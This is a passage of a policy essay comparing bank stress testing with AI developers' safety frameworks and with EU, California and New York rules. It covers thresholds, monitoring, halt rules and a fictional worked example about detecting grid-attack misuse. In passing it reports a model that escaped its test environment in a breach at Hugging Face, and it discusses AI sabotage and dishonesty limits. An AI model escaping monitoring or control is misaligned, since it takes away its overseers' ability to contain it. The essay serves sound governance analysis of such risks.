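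The freeze was a temporary measure within a longer reform. In April 2025, the Federal Reserve (2025) had proposed averaging results over two years, because the hypothetical recession changes every year and the results change with it. According to FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes to Amend Stress Capital Buffer Requirement*, the proposal would also move the date a new buffer takes effect to 1 January, giving banks three more months to comply.

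Adriana Kugler, then a governor, voted for the proposal but explained her reservation about the delay that averaging causes in her *Statement on Stress Test Proposal* (2025). With equal weights on both years, the financial statements behind a buffer would be 18 months old on average when the buffer took effect. For a buffer starting in January 2028, one set of accounts would be a year old and the other two years old.

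In October 2025 the Federal Reserve also proposed opening its models and scenarios to public comment. Bowman argued that the test had always had limited transparency, unreasonable swings from year to year and no meaningful appeals process, according to the American Bankers Association's magazine, the ABA Banking Journal (2025). The association and the other plaintiffs in the lawsuit over the tests said that outsiders could now point out flaws in the models.

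Barr answered that banks would use what they learned to game the test. His *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025) predicted overly optimistic projections and weaker capital requirements. He had earlier warned of a "one-way ratchet", in which banks challenge whatever raises their capital requirements and keep quiet about risks that the models underestimate. It should eventually be possible to check this using the public comments. If the ratchet is real, most of the corrections that banks request, and most that the Federal Reserve accepts, will lower requirements.

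The final rules of 30 September 2026 follow the 2025 proposals closely. Averaging starts in 2028 so that it uses only results from models that have been open to comment, and it applies to banks tested two years running. Banks with large trading businesses will face two market shocks each year, and the one that produces the larger loss will count. This makes the test harder to game, because a bank that arranges its positions to survive one shock may still lose heavily under the other.

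### Twelve AI safety frameworks

AI developers have no equivalent of the buffer to freeze. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of what they have promised instead. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' published safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0 percent on a criterion it didn't mention and 100 percent on one it met to the highest standard, and firm commitments scored higher than discretionary ones.

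Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33. The median was 18, and Cohere scored lowest with 8. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, so the low scores don't result only from criteria that no developer has worked out how to meet.

The researchers graded documents, and a company may do more or less than it writes down, so the scores don't measure how safe the companies are. The researchers deliberately chose an ambitious benchmark and acknowledge that scoring involves judgement. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Anthropic has since replaced the May 2025 policy that the researchers assessed.

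Their main conclusion is that vague commitments make it hard to predict what a company will decide, or to tell afterwards whether it kept its word. Ten of the twelve companies scored 50 percent or more for describing how they decide whether to go ahead with a model, the strongest part of their decision-making provisions. But none scored above 10 percent for measurable safeguard thresholds, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around a model's filters. Most frameworks therefore describe a decision process without specifying which results lead to which decisions.

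The link from testing back to scenarios is just as weak. No company scored above 10 percent for incorporating its red teams' findings into its account of how harm could occur. If testers find a new way to steal a model, the frameworks don't require the company to reconsider its theft scenarios, though its staff may well do so anyway.

### Which explanations hold up

Scenario findings may stay advisory partly because nobody agrees how likely the scenarios are. Stelling and colleagues found that no company published probability or severity scores for its risk scenarios or defined the risk it would accept as a combination of the two. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't specify what chance of such harm would be too high.

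When people decide case by case, disagreement about probability can change the decision. Suppose that delaying a model would cost its developer $500 million and might prevent a $100 billion catastrophe. The delay is worth its cost if it has more than a 0.5 percent chance of preventing the catastrophe. One analyst might put that chance at 0.1 percent and another at 2 percent, and there may be no track record to show which estimate is better.

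Like AI scenarios, the Federal Reserve's recession scenario has no agreed probability, but the Fed used it for years to set banks' capital buffers. A binding rule needs someone with the authority to choose a scenario, and they can choose one without knowing how likely it is.

The lack of a common unit also makes AI rules harder to write, because a common unit makes a binding rule easier to calculate and defend. But a common unit is neither necessary nor sufficient for results to be binding. The Federal Reserve could once use a qualitative objection to block a bank's dividends over poor risk management, which has no unit, while the climate exercises expressed losses in money and had no binding effect.

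Disputes over whether a scenario is plausible do more damage. Cohere excludes the risk of AI systems acting autonomously or copying themselves from its framework, arguing that research on such risks lacks mature methods and clear theories of how the harm would occur. Once a company excludes a scenario for these reasons, no finding about it can affect a decision. In banking, the dispute over models and scenarios led to a lawsuit and then to a year without new buffers, even though the regulator had legal backing, so a similar dispute would probably weaken a voluntary rule sooner.

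The cost of a false alarm also matters, particularly who pays it. In the example above, the developer bears the full $500 million cost of the delay, but most of the $100 billion in damage would fall on other people. If the developer's own share of the damage were $5 billion, the delay would make financial sense for it only if the chance of preventing the catastrophe were above 10 percent. At 2 percent, the delay would lose the company money even though it would be well worth it for the public, and improving the scenario would not change that.

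Banks have the same conflict of interest, but their graduated rule makes mistakes less serious. The 16 banks that did not receive relief in 2026 had buffers above what the latest test implied, and there was no crisis. When the only possible response to a finding is to cancel a launch, managers will want to be nearly certain first, which scenarios rarely allow.

Findings may stay advisory because the people who write scenarios don't make the decisions. Shell's experience gives this some support. Pierre Wack, who led the oil company's scenario planning in the 1970s, recalled in *Scenarios: Uncharted Waters Ahead* (1985) that early scenarios gave managers raw uncertainties and little basis for exercising judgement. His team responded by working on how managers understood the oil market, without seeking power over their decisions, and Shell became the standard success story of scenario planning.

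However, including decision makers in a scenario exercise isn't enough to make them act on its findings. In *Confronting Strategic Inertia in a Top Management Team* (2002), Gerard Hodgkinson and George Wright described an exercise they had run for a company's senior managers, including its chief executive. The managers saw threats to which they had no comfortable response, and they avoided choosing one. The researchers attributed this to the psychological stress of facing several bad options. This is one company, described by the researchers whose exercise failed, but it fits the UK experience, where regulators had to require senior managers to sign off their tests.

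OpenAI has an unusually well-defined advisory group that reviews evidence about a model and recommends what to do. Giving the analysts this formal role has improved their advice, but the advice isn't binding. Stelling and colleagues, who gave the structure a score of 90 percent, note that OpenAI's leadership can make decisions without the group's participation.

The last of the six explanations, managers' wish to keep their options open, has the best support. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to major steps, including pauses in development. They also report a more telling case at xAI, whose draft framework had specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded those thresholds on cyber evaluations, and the final framework, published in August, no longer contained them. xAI may have removed the thresholds for technical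 reasons, but if they had been binding, they would have applied to a product already on the market.

A company may keep discretion in good faith. The tests are new, and a company that commits to a number today may discover next year that it measured the wrong thing. Stelling and colleagues accept that some flexibility may be pragmatic and that detailed commitments can expose a company to legal liability. The Federal Reserve's board made a similar choice in February 2026, when it held back a formula whose inputs it no longer fully trusted. However, the board's vote was public, a dissent was published, and the old requirement stayed in force. An AI developer that relies on the phrase "as appropriate" can make an exception without telling anyone.

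### The case for leaving findings advisory

Scenario work is arguably more useful when nothing depends on it. If a bad result costs money or delays a product, the exercise's designers will come under pressure to make it milder. Staff may also leave out their most worrying ideas, or raise them in conversation instead of in a memo. Bloomberg Law's *Fed's Barr Offers Alternative Reforms to Big-Bank Stress Test* (2025) reported that Barr wanted to separate bank stress tests from capital levels partly to keep the tests rigorous.

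It is hard to tell from recent US stress tests whether this has happened. The projected fall in bank capital has shrunk, as one would expect if the scenarios were getting milder, but the Federal Reserve's two latest scenarios don't clearly fit that explanation.

| | 2025 scenario | 2026 scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Peak unemployment | 10 percent | 10 percent |
| Fall in economic output | 7.8 percent | 4.6 percent |
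| Fall in house prices | 33 percent | 30 percent |
| Fall in commercial property prices | 30 percent | 39 percent |
| Fall in share prices | 50 percent | 58 percent |
| Low point of the ten-year Treasury yield | 1.0 percent | 2.3 percent |

The recession in the 2026 scenario is shallower, but it hits commercial property and shares harder. The Federal Reserve reports that projected loan losses rose, partly because banks had lent more and partly because parts of the scenario were more severe. The milder result came mainly from higher projected income, which the Levy Economics Institute criticises, so anyone who checked only the scenarios for signs of softening would have missed the change.

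The 2026 scenario is also a poor test of the theory, because the board finalised it the same day it froze the buffers, so no bank's requirement depended on it. A better comparison would cover several years with and without capital consequences, but US regulators haven't produced one.

The worry about candour seems to apply more strongly to AI developers than to banks. The Federal Reserve writes its own stress test scenario, so the banks' staff can't tone it down. At an AI company, the people who imagine how a model might escape or help an attacker often work alongside the people who want to release it. If any plausible memo could stop a launch, managers would soon want a say in who could write one.

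Advisory work has problems with candour too, though. A manager can discourage unwelcome findings even when they bind nobody, and the executives in Hodgkinson and Wright's case avoided such findings although no capital charge was at stake. People who see their reports change nothing may also stop putting much effort into them. So keeping everything advisory protects frank analysis only if someone has a reason to read it.

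### Separating exploration from the tests that bind

A regulator or developer can make some scenarios binding and keep others advisory. For UK banks, losses in the supervisor's stress test already count towards the capital they need, while the reverse stress test is a tool for finding weak points. The Federal Reserve has also tried exploratory scenarios alongside its main test (Barr, *Statement on Stress Test Proposal*, 2025). In 2024, for example, it examined additional funding and trading shocks that had no effect on any bank's buffer.

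An AI developer could keep a large set of exploratory scenarios and a small set of binding ones. Staff and outside experts would write the exploratory scenarios freely, including strange ones. Once or twice a year, a committee independent of the product teams would choose a few that were severe, credible and measurable, and turn them into tests with fixed consequences for later models. The writers would know that an alarming memo about the current model couldn't by itself cancel its launch, which should make it easier to be frank.

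The delay between the memo and the binding test is also the design's main weakness. Someone might discover during an exploratory exercise that a model already in use can get out of its test environment, and waiting for the next selection round would be absurd. The developer therefore needs a separate emergency procedure for evidence of a present danger, as opposed to a scenario describing a possible one. The Federal Reserve can similarly make a bank resubmit a flawed capital plan at any time of year.

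Developers would still try to game the binding tests. A developer that knows the exact attack its filters will face can train them against that attack and little else. The developer could instead publish the kind of attack, the attacker's budget and the pass mark, and let outside testers choose the actual attacks. The Federal Reserve's two market shocks work in a similar way, since a bank that prepares only for one may be exposed to the other. Keeping some details secret would make the test harder to predict, but it would also revive the complaint that led the banks to sue.

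A company could also defeat the arrangement by leaving every awkward scenario in the exploratory set. To make this harder, the committee could be required to choose a minimum number of scenarios each year and explain in writing why it rejected any that its own experts ranked among the most serious. An outside reviewer with access to the rejected scenarios could then tell whether the company left them out because they were implausible or because acting on them would be expensive.

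## What current AI policies and rules bind

AI developers' published policies most often restrict release to customers. Fewer restrict training or internal use, and they differ in whether a bad finding stops anything or only has to be explained. In 2025, METR still found that these policies commonly included a commitment to halt development if dangerous capabilities appeared before the safeguards did. Current versions vary widely in how much of that commitment they keep.

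### Anthropic's mandatory analysis

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 8 July 2026, the fifth version since February. For each dangerous capability, the policy lists what Anthropic plans to do and, in a separate column, what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Anthropic uses the industry column to guide its planning and policy work, but states that it can't commit to following those recommendations on its own.

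Under the industry column, once a model can significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, its developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but doesn't guarantee it. It does promise to keep access controls, attack testing, security measures, and filters on users' questions and the model's answers that are at least as robust as its first "Constitutional Classifiers". It may change the details as long as the protection stays at least as strong.

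This is one of the firmest commitments in the policy, and Anthropic could test it by running its automated attacker against the original and current versions every month. If the current version did worse than the original, that would be a clear breach, although the policy doesn't specify what would happen next.

The recommendation for the industry and Anthropic's own plan differ more for AI systems that might sabotage their developer's work. Under the recommendation, developers would make a strong argument that such systems won't commit sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe. Anthropic plans to use its Risk Reports to describe the systems' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring, and the overall level of risk.

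These reports appear every three to six months, on a schedule separate from model releases. Each one covers Anthropic's public models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. It also covers internal models if their risks from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend) or from automated research are significantly greater than those of the models in earlier reports.

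When Anthropic releases a model between Risk Reports, it must publish a separate risk analysis only if it judges the model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed. If it judges that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, so staff could use the model for weeks before the analysis appears. The next Risk Report must discuss whether the decision to use the model still seems reasonable.

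A Risk Report must assess the danger each threat still poses after safeguards, discuss whether Anthropic has crossed the relevant threshold, and compare its safeguards with the industry recommendations where relevant. It must then explain "whether, and if so why" the benefits justify the risks. A report can therefore conclude that they don't, but the policy attaches no consequence to that conclusion outside the competitor clauses in an appendix.

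Anthropic's experts draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about any deployment or development plans that depend on it. They share the decision, the report and the internal criticism with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors.

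Suppose a report estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance that a model will contribute to a catastrophe within a year, and also expects the model to speed up medical research. One pair of executives might keep the model on sale and another might withdraw it. Either decision would follow the policy if the report explained the executives' reasoning, so an outsider couldn't predict the decision by reading the policy.

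If Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on other developers' models already posing similar risks, the policy requires the board and the Trust to explicitly approve the report. This extra requirement is well chosen, because almost any company in a competitive market could make that argument. However, the policy doesn't specify what the board and the Trust should decide.

Outside reviewers have less power. They can publish their disagreement but can't block a model. Anthropic must obtain a full external review only when a report covers a model past Anthropic's automated research threshold and the public version leaves out information readers need to judge the risk. The Trust can also request a review. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so their criticism will often arrive after the executives have decided. Anthropic says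 it will try to move towards having the review finished before the board and the Trust see the report.

Other provisions make it harder to hide a bad decision. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report, and Anthropic must maintain the practices it describes there or report the changes. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were safe.

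In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research centre GovAI welcomes the added transparency but notes that the reports still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose about itself. GovAI would rather have a company admit its constraints than maintain promises it won't honour, though it worries that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Its preference is reasonable, but Anthropic's openness about its discretion doesn't help a government or a customer who needs to know in advance what the company will do after a bad report.

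Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it may pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, even if its policy doesn't require a pause. Managers who want to pause can cite this if others object that the policy gives no basis for it, but the clarification doesn't oblige anyone to pause.

### Policies that name a stop

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is more specific about consequences. It sets two danger levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level needs security controls during development. If it is High for weapons or cyberattacks, it also needs safeguards against misuse before external release. If it is High for cyberattacks, it also needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use.

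At the Critical level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, this lets development resume once OpenAI has specified the safeguards. But another passage requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, so OpenAI would presumably have to put them in place too. A similar rule should state whether work can resume when the safeguards are specified, when they are running, or when they have withstood an attack.

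The framework is strict about what follows a Critical finding, but whether a model receives one also depends on judgement. OpenAI fixes score levels for its automated tests in advance, but a high score alone doesn't determine whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. The Safety Advisory Group weighs the scores against other evidence and advises OpenAI's leadership, which can reject the advice. A committee of the board oversees the leadership's decision.

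It also covers some decisions to widen access. A new review is due if OpenAI significantly changes how people can use an existing model, such as by letting customers train it further or publishing its weights, and the old safety reports no longer apply. A gradual rise in the number of users doesn't clearly require a new review.

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it would rewrite the framework. Most of the text dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The break-in at Hugging Face had shown that testing a model internally can be dangerous. OpenAI also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be Critical for cyberattacks, which OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September.

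The replacement was still unfinished on 28 September, when OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). OpenAI was working on a framework to codify this requirement. It described full safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments like those used in aviation and nuclear power, as an aspiration.

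OpenAI has introduced stricter rules for day-to-day operations. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out a procedure for the most serious monitoring alerts, which indicate that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary. The system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

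This procedure puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. A team that is still unsure after half an hour should stop, whereas teams that are unsure about a launch often go ahead. The word "expected" weakens the procedure, since the announcement doesn't explain what happens if a team lets the activity run.

The procedure works only where monitoring is on. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI hadn't been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools. It estimates that this adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of running the monitored models. A company under pressure to save money would have reason to narrow this coverage,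 so the rule should protect the coverage as well as the response to alerts.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment stages. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes the details. A model must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before it enters the next stage. The Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions at each stage, and the board's safety committee oversees them.

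OpenAI's frontier models train without an internet connection during research. If the monitoring system detects that a model has reached the internet, it calls security staff and stops the work automatically. Staff can also order a stop from a central control system, which cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds even if the researcher's program has no off switch. 日本時事新聞 attributes the 35 seconds to a delay in checking permissions, which OpenAI is trying to eliminate.

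The automatic stop is close to a fully binding rule because its trigger is observable, its consequence is fixed, and it takes effect without a meeting. But it covers only a single piece of work. The larger decision of whether to train a more capable model or move it out of research still goes through a review whose standard depends on judgement.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, in its third version of September 2025, defines "critical capability levels" for several kinds of danger. When a model reaches one of them, staff must write a safety case, and the model can go on general release only after a corporate governance body finds the case adequate. The company decides what counts as adequate. The 2025 version extended this review to large-scale internal use of models with the most advanced abilities in AI research.

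Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 made the most direct use of scenarios. Meta started from catastrophic outcomes and worked back to the events that could produce them, much as a bank does in a reverse stress test. Meta would stop developing a model if the model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of these scenarios and Meta couldn't reduce the risk. If a model would help significantly but not enough to make the scenario possible, Meta would not release it until safeguards had lowered the risk.

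Meta updated the framework in April 2026 under the title *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, but the earlier design is still instructive because it assigns each scenario a consequence without requiring an estimate of the scenario's likelihood. However, the strictest consequence applies only if Meta's model would "uniquely" enable the scenario. If a competitor's model already enabled the same attack, Meta could argue that this condition was not met.

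### xAI's limit of 1 in 20

xAI took the opposite approach from Anthropic. Its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 makes deployment depend on the model answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, meaning requests for help with things like biological or chemical weapons that it's supposed to refuse. It adds a limit for honesty. On MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure, the model must be dishonest in fewer than half of the cases.

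With a numeric limit like this, two people who run the same test on the same model should reach roughly the same decision, whatever they think of the launch date. A manager can't call a 7 percent rate acceptable in context without visibly departing from the rule. Unlike a capability threshold, the limit applies to a safeguard's performance, so testing against it can also reveal a filter that has stopped working.

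But a small test can pass a model whose true rate exceeds the limit. If the model answers 3 of 100 queries, it passes with a measured rate of 3 percent, though its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 percent to more than 8 percent. If it answers 30 of 1,000, the plausible range narrows to about 2 to 4 percent. A rule therefore needs either a minimum sample size or a requirement that the upper end of the range stay below 5 percent.

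Attackers can also try more than once. If a model has a 4 percent chance of answering each attempt, and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 20 times has a 56 percent chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model may refuse some questions every time and answer others every time. A determined attacker may still succeed much more often than the average rate by learning from each refusal.

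An average also treats all restricted queries alike. A model can pass after answering the four most dangerous questions in a set of 100 but fail after answering six fairly harmless ones. The choice of questions, which the developer normally makes, therefore matters as much as the limit. The honesty limit has a more basic problem, because a model can lie in 49 percent of the cases and still pass.

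These weaknesses may help explain why Stelling and colleagues gave xAI a low score for measurable safeguard thresholds, even though the company published a number. Numbers make a decision predictable and let outsiders argue about whether the number is right. Anthropic's reports can address an unfamiliar danger that no fixed test covers, but they give outsiders much less to hold the company to.

The table compares the main rule in each developer's policy.

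| Developer | Decision covered | Trigger | Required response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Continued development and deployment | A reporting date every three to six months, or a significantly riskier model | Publish a risk analysis and explain whether the benefits justify the risks | The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and Trust if the case leans on other developers' risks |
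| OpenAI (April 2025, under revision) | Release, some internal use and, at the Critical level, development | A judgement that the model has reached a High or Critical capability | Add safeguards, or halt development | Leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Release and some large-scale internal use | The model reaches a critical capability level | Write a safety case and hold the model back until it is approved | A corporate governance body |
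| Meta (February 2025, since updated) | Development and release | The model could enable, or significantly help with, a catastrophic scenario | Stop development, or withhold release | Senior managers |
| xAI (August 2025) | Release | The model answers 1 in 20 or more restricted queries | Don't deploy the model | The test result largely settles it |

### Acceptance criteria in the EU Code of Practice

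The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are large-scale harms to public health, safety or society. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how to do this. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

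The safety and security chapter comes closer than any of the voluntary policies to tying scenarios to a decision. Under Measure 2.2, a company develops scenarios showing how each systemic risk could lead to harm. Measures 3.1 to 3.5 cover the analysis, including model evaluations, risk modelling and estimates of how likely and severe the harm would be. Under Measure 4.1, the company sets criteria in its framework for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and applies them with a safety margin.

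Under Measure 4.2, the company may proceed with developing, selling or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must take steps such as adding safeguards, restricting access or withdrawing the model, and then repeat the assessment. The company must also report to the EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Under Measure 7.2, the report must explain the company's reasons for proceeding and the foreseeable conditions under which they would no longer hold.

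That last requirement could be very useful. Suppose a company considers a model acceptable because its monitoring detects break-ins within ten minutes. The company would have to state that the judgement no longer holds if detection becomes much slower. Someone could then check that condition every month, long after launch.

The company still writes its own criteria. Measure 4.1 requires it to define measurable tiers, based on what the model can do, for four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. The tiers must include at least one that the model hasn't reached. The Code doesn't set a common maximum level of risk, so two companies could define different tiers and reach opposite decisions about similar models. Each would have to justify its choice to the AI Office.

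OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May, explains how the company meets the Code and California's law. It has three tiers for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. If the risk left after safeguards is above an acceptable level, OpenAI doesn't deploy the model until it has reduced the risk. OpenAI has sometimes treated a new threshold as crossed when it couldn't rule out that a model had reached it, which is a sensible way to add a safety margin.

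OpenAI lists no tiers for harmful manipulation, one of the four dangers that need them, and describes its approach as exploratory. Its highest cyberattack tier has almost the same wording as the Critical level, which Astra has reached. Measure 4.1 requires an unreached tier, so OpenAI would need to add a fourth tier for cyberattacks.

The Commission enforces the AI Act, not the Code itself. Signing the Code gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act, and a company that refuses must show by other means that its precautions are adequate. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, test models, order a developer to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

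These powers are weakest for the earliest decisions. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Measure 4.2 also covers development, but it's unclear how far the Commission could punish a signatory for continuing training that it should have paused. A developer designing its own rule would do better to cover training explicitly than to rely on the Code.

### Weakening a framework under state law

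California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. The framework must describe, among other things, the developer's capability thresholds, its safeguards, and how it reviews them before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company.

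The law doesn't prohibit any model or set a maximum level of risk. It requires developers to publish a report with each new frontier model and to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal use. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if death or serious injury is an imminent danger. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

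This law allows a developer to weaken its own framework. If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's permission. The new framework must still cover all the required subjects, though it can set a lower standard on any of them.

Suppose a framework forbids release if attackers get past the filters in more than 5 of 100 tests, and a new model fails 8. Releasing the model anyway would violate the law. But the statute as written would allow the company to raise the limit to 10, release the model the next day, and publish the change with its reasons three weeks later. The required explanation would be embarrassing, which may deter some companies. The $1 million penalty alone probably wouldn't, since a delay might cost $500 million.

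A developer could close this gap itself by promising that a change will apply only to models it starts training afterwards. Anthropic's voluntary policy partly closes it by requiring the board to approve any change after consulting the Trust, and Anthropic to publish the new version no later than the day it takes effect. OpenAI's procedure for updating its governance framework is looser. OpenAI's legal staff oversee updates, and the company presents material ones to the board's safety committee for oversight and publishes the reasons within 30 days.

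The framework that California enforces may also differ from the one people quote. OpenAI names the *Frontier Governance Framework*, not the *Preparedness Framework*, as its California document. The former covers smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but omits the latter's instruction to halt development at the Critical level. Its explicit prohibition concerns deployment. Anthropic likewise addresses SB 53 in a separate compliance framework and calls the *Responsible Scaling Policy* voluntary.

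SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. This rule might apply to a promise in a voluntary policy that the developer never meant to keep, but it would be much harder to use against a developer that made the promise sincerely and later changed its mind.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's version would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor removed that ban and brought the law close to California's. Large developers will have to publish a framework and follow it, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million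 for later ones.

As in California, developers in New York can rewrite their frameworks if they disclose the changes. The original ban on "unreasonable risk" would have applied whatever a company's framework contained. But the vagueness of that term was a serious weakness, because a court might have had to interpret it after the harm had occurred. A clearer law could require developers to set measurable limits and forbid them to loosen a limit for a model that has already failed it.

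### What is bound, decision by decision

The table covers the five decisions from starting training to building a successor. The "bound" column includes rules with a fixed consequence, even if someone at the company has to judge whether the trigger has been met. Very few of these rules are binding in the strict sense.

| Decision | Bound by a rule | Needs only a documented judgement | Uncovered |
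|---|---|---|---|
| Starting or continuing a training run | OpenAI halts development at the Critical level and automatically stops research work that reaches the internet; EU Code signatories may develop a model only if they accept its risks | Anthropic's executives decide on the basis of a Risk Report; OpenAI plans to require safety documentation for frontier training | California and New York set no condition for training; xAI's limits apply only to deployment |
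| Using the model inside the company | OpenAI requires safeguards before large-scale use of a model with High cyber capability; Google DeepMind requires an approved safety case for some large-scale use | Anthropic analyses significantly riskier internal models, sometimes after use begins; California requires summaries of the risk | Small-scale use of research models, unless monitoring or isolation rules apply |
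| Releasing it to customers | xAI's 1 in 20 limit; OpenAI's safeguards at the High level; Google DeepMind's safety case; Measure 4.2 of the EU Code | Anthropic's weighing of risks and benefits; California's report with each new frontier model | No California or New York rule forbids releasing a dangerous model |
| Widening access later | The EU Code requires restriction or withdrawal if the risks become unacceptable | OpenAI reviews significant changes, such as publishing the weights; Anthropic reports changes to its safeguards | Gradual growth in users, tools and exemptions |
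| Using it to build its successor | OpenAI halts development if self-improvement becomes Critical | Anthropic assesses automated research in its Risk Reports | Growing reliance on AI researchers below the companies' thresholds |

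## Turning a scenario into an observable trigger

Few of the rules that AI developers now follow start from something that two people could measure and agree on. A developer that wants such a rule can begin with a described failure and work towards a number:

1. State the failure, including how much harm counts.
2. Work back through everything the failure needs in order to happen.
3. Find a step that someone can measure before the harm occurs.
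4. Set a limit on that measurement, with a safety margin.
5. Name the test, its date and who runs it.

### An invented case: 48 hours of undetected misuse

This case and its numbers are fictional. Staff at an AI company worry that criminals will use its model to attack a power grid. "A serious cyberattack" is too vague to test, so they describe the failure as a small group with an ordinary customer account cutting off power to at least 100,000 homes for a day.

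To do this, the group first needs a model that has stopped refusing its requests. Then it has to get into the grid operator's network and take control of the equipment. The company can't see inside the operator's network, and by that stage it would probably be too late. It can measure how often its own filters fail, but some attackers will always get through. Between getting past the filters and entering the network, the group has to work with the model for a long time on the company's own computers. When the company's security experts rehearse the attack, they find that serious harm needs at least 48 hours of undetected misuse.

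The company can therefore measure the time from a group's first harmful request to when staff cut off its account. It runs drills in which an attack team plays the criminals without warning the people who monitor accounts.

The company sets a limit of 24 hours at the 95th percentile, so 19 out of 20 attempts must end within a day. It halves the 48 hours because the experts may have overestimated how long the attack takes, and because real criminals may hide their work better than the attack team does.

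In the first round of drills, the median time to detect an attacker and cut off access is 20 hours, and the 95th percentile is 60. The trigger fires because 1 attempt in 20 lasts 60 hours or more, at least 12 hours longer than the attack takes. A typical attacker would lose access less than halfway through, but attackers can choose when to start, and a group that starts on the Friday before a public holiday is more likely to get the slow response than the typical one.

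The company can work out the 24-hour limit from the amount of risk it is willing to accept. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung recommend setting capability thresholds in a similar way. A risk threshold states directly how much risk is too much, such as a maximum yearly chance of a given disaster. They consider it more principled than a capability threshold but harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore argue that companies should use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and for now rely mainly on capability thresholds when making decisions.

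Suppose the company accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance of this blackout each year. It expects one serious attempt a year, and it thinks a group with 48 uninterrupted hours would succeed 2 percent of the time. So at most 0.5 percent of attempts can last that long, because 0.5 percent of 2 percent is 1 in 10,000. The table shows roughly how many attempts would last that long if response times follow a lognormal distribution, a common pattern in which a few cases take much longer than the rest.

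| | First round of drills | Just meeting the limit, with the same spread |
|---|---|---|
| Median response | 20 hours | 8 hours |
| 95th percentile | 60 hours | 24 hours |
| Attempts lasting more than 48 hours | 9.5 percent | 0.4 percent |
| Yearly chance of the blackout | About 1 in 530 | About 1 in 14,000 |

The company is running about 19 times the risk it accepts. It could bring the median down to 8 hours, but it would probably do better to find out what went wrong in the slowest drills.

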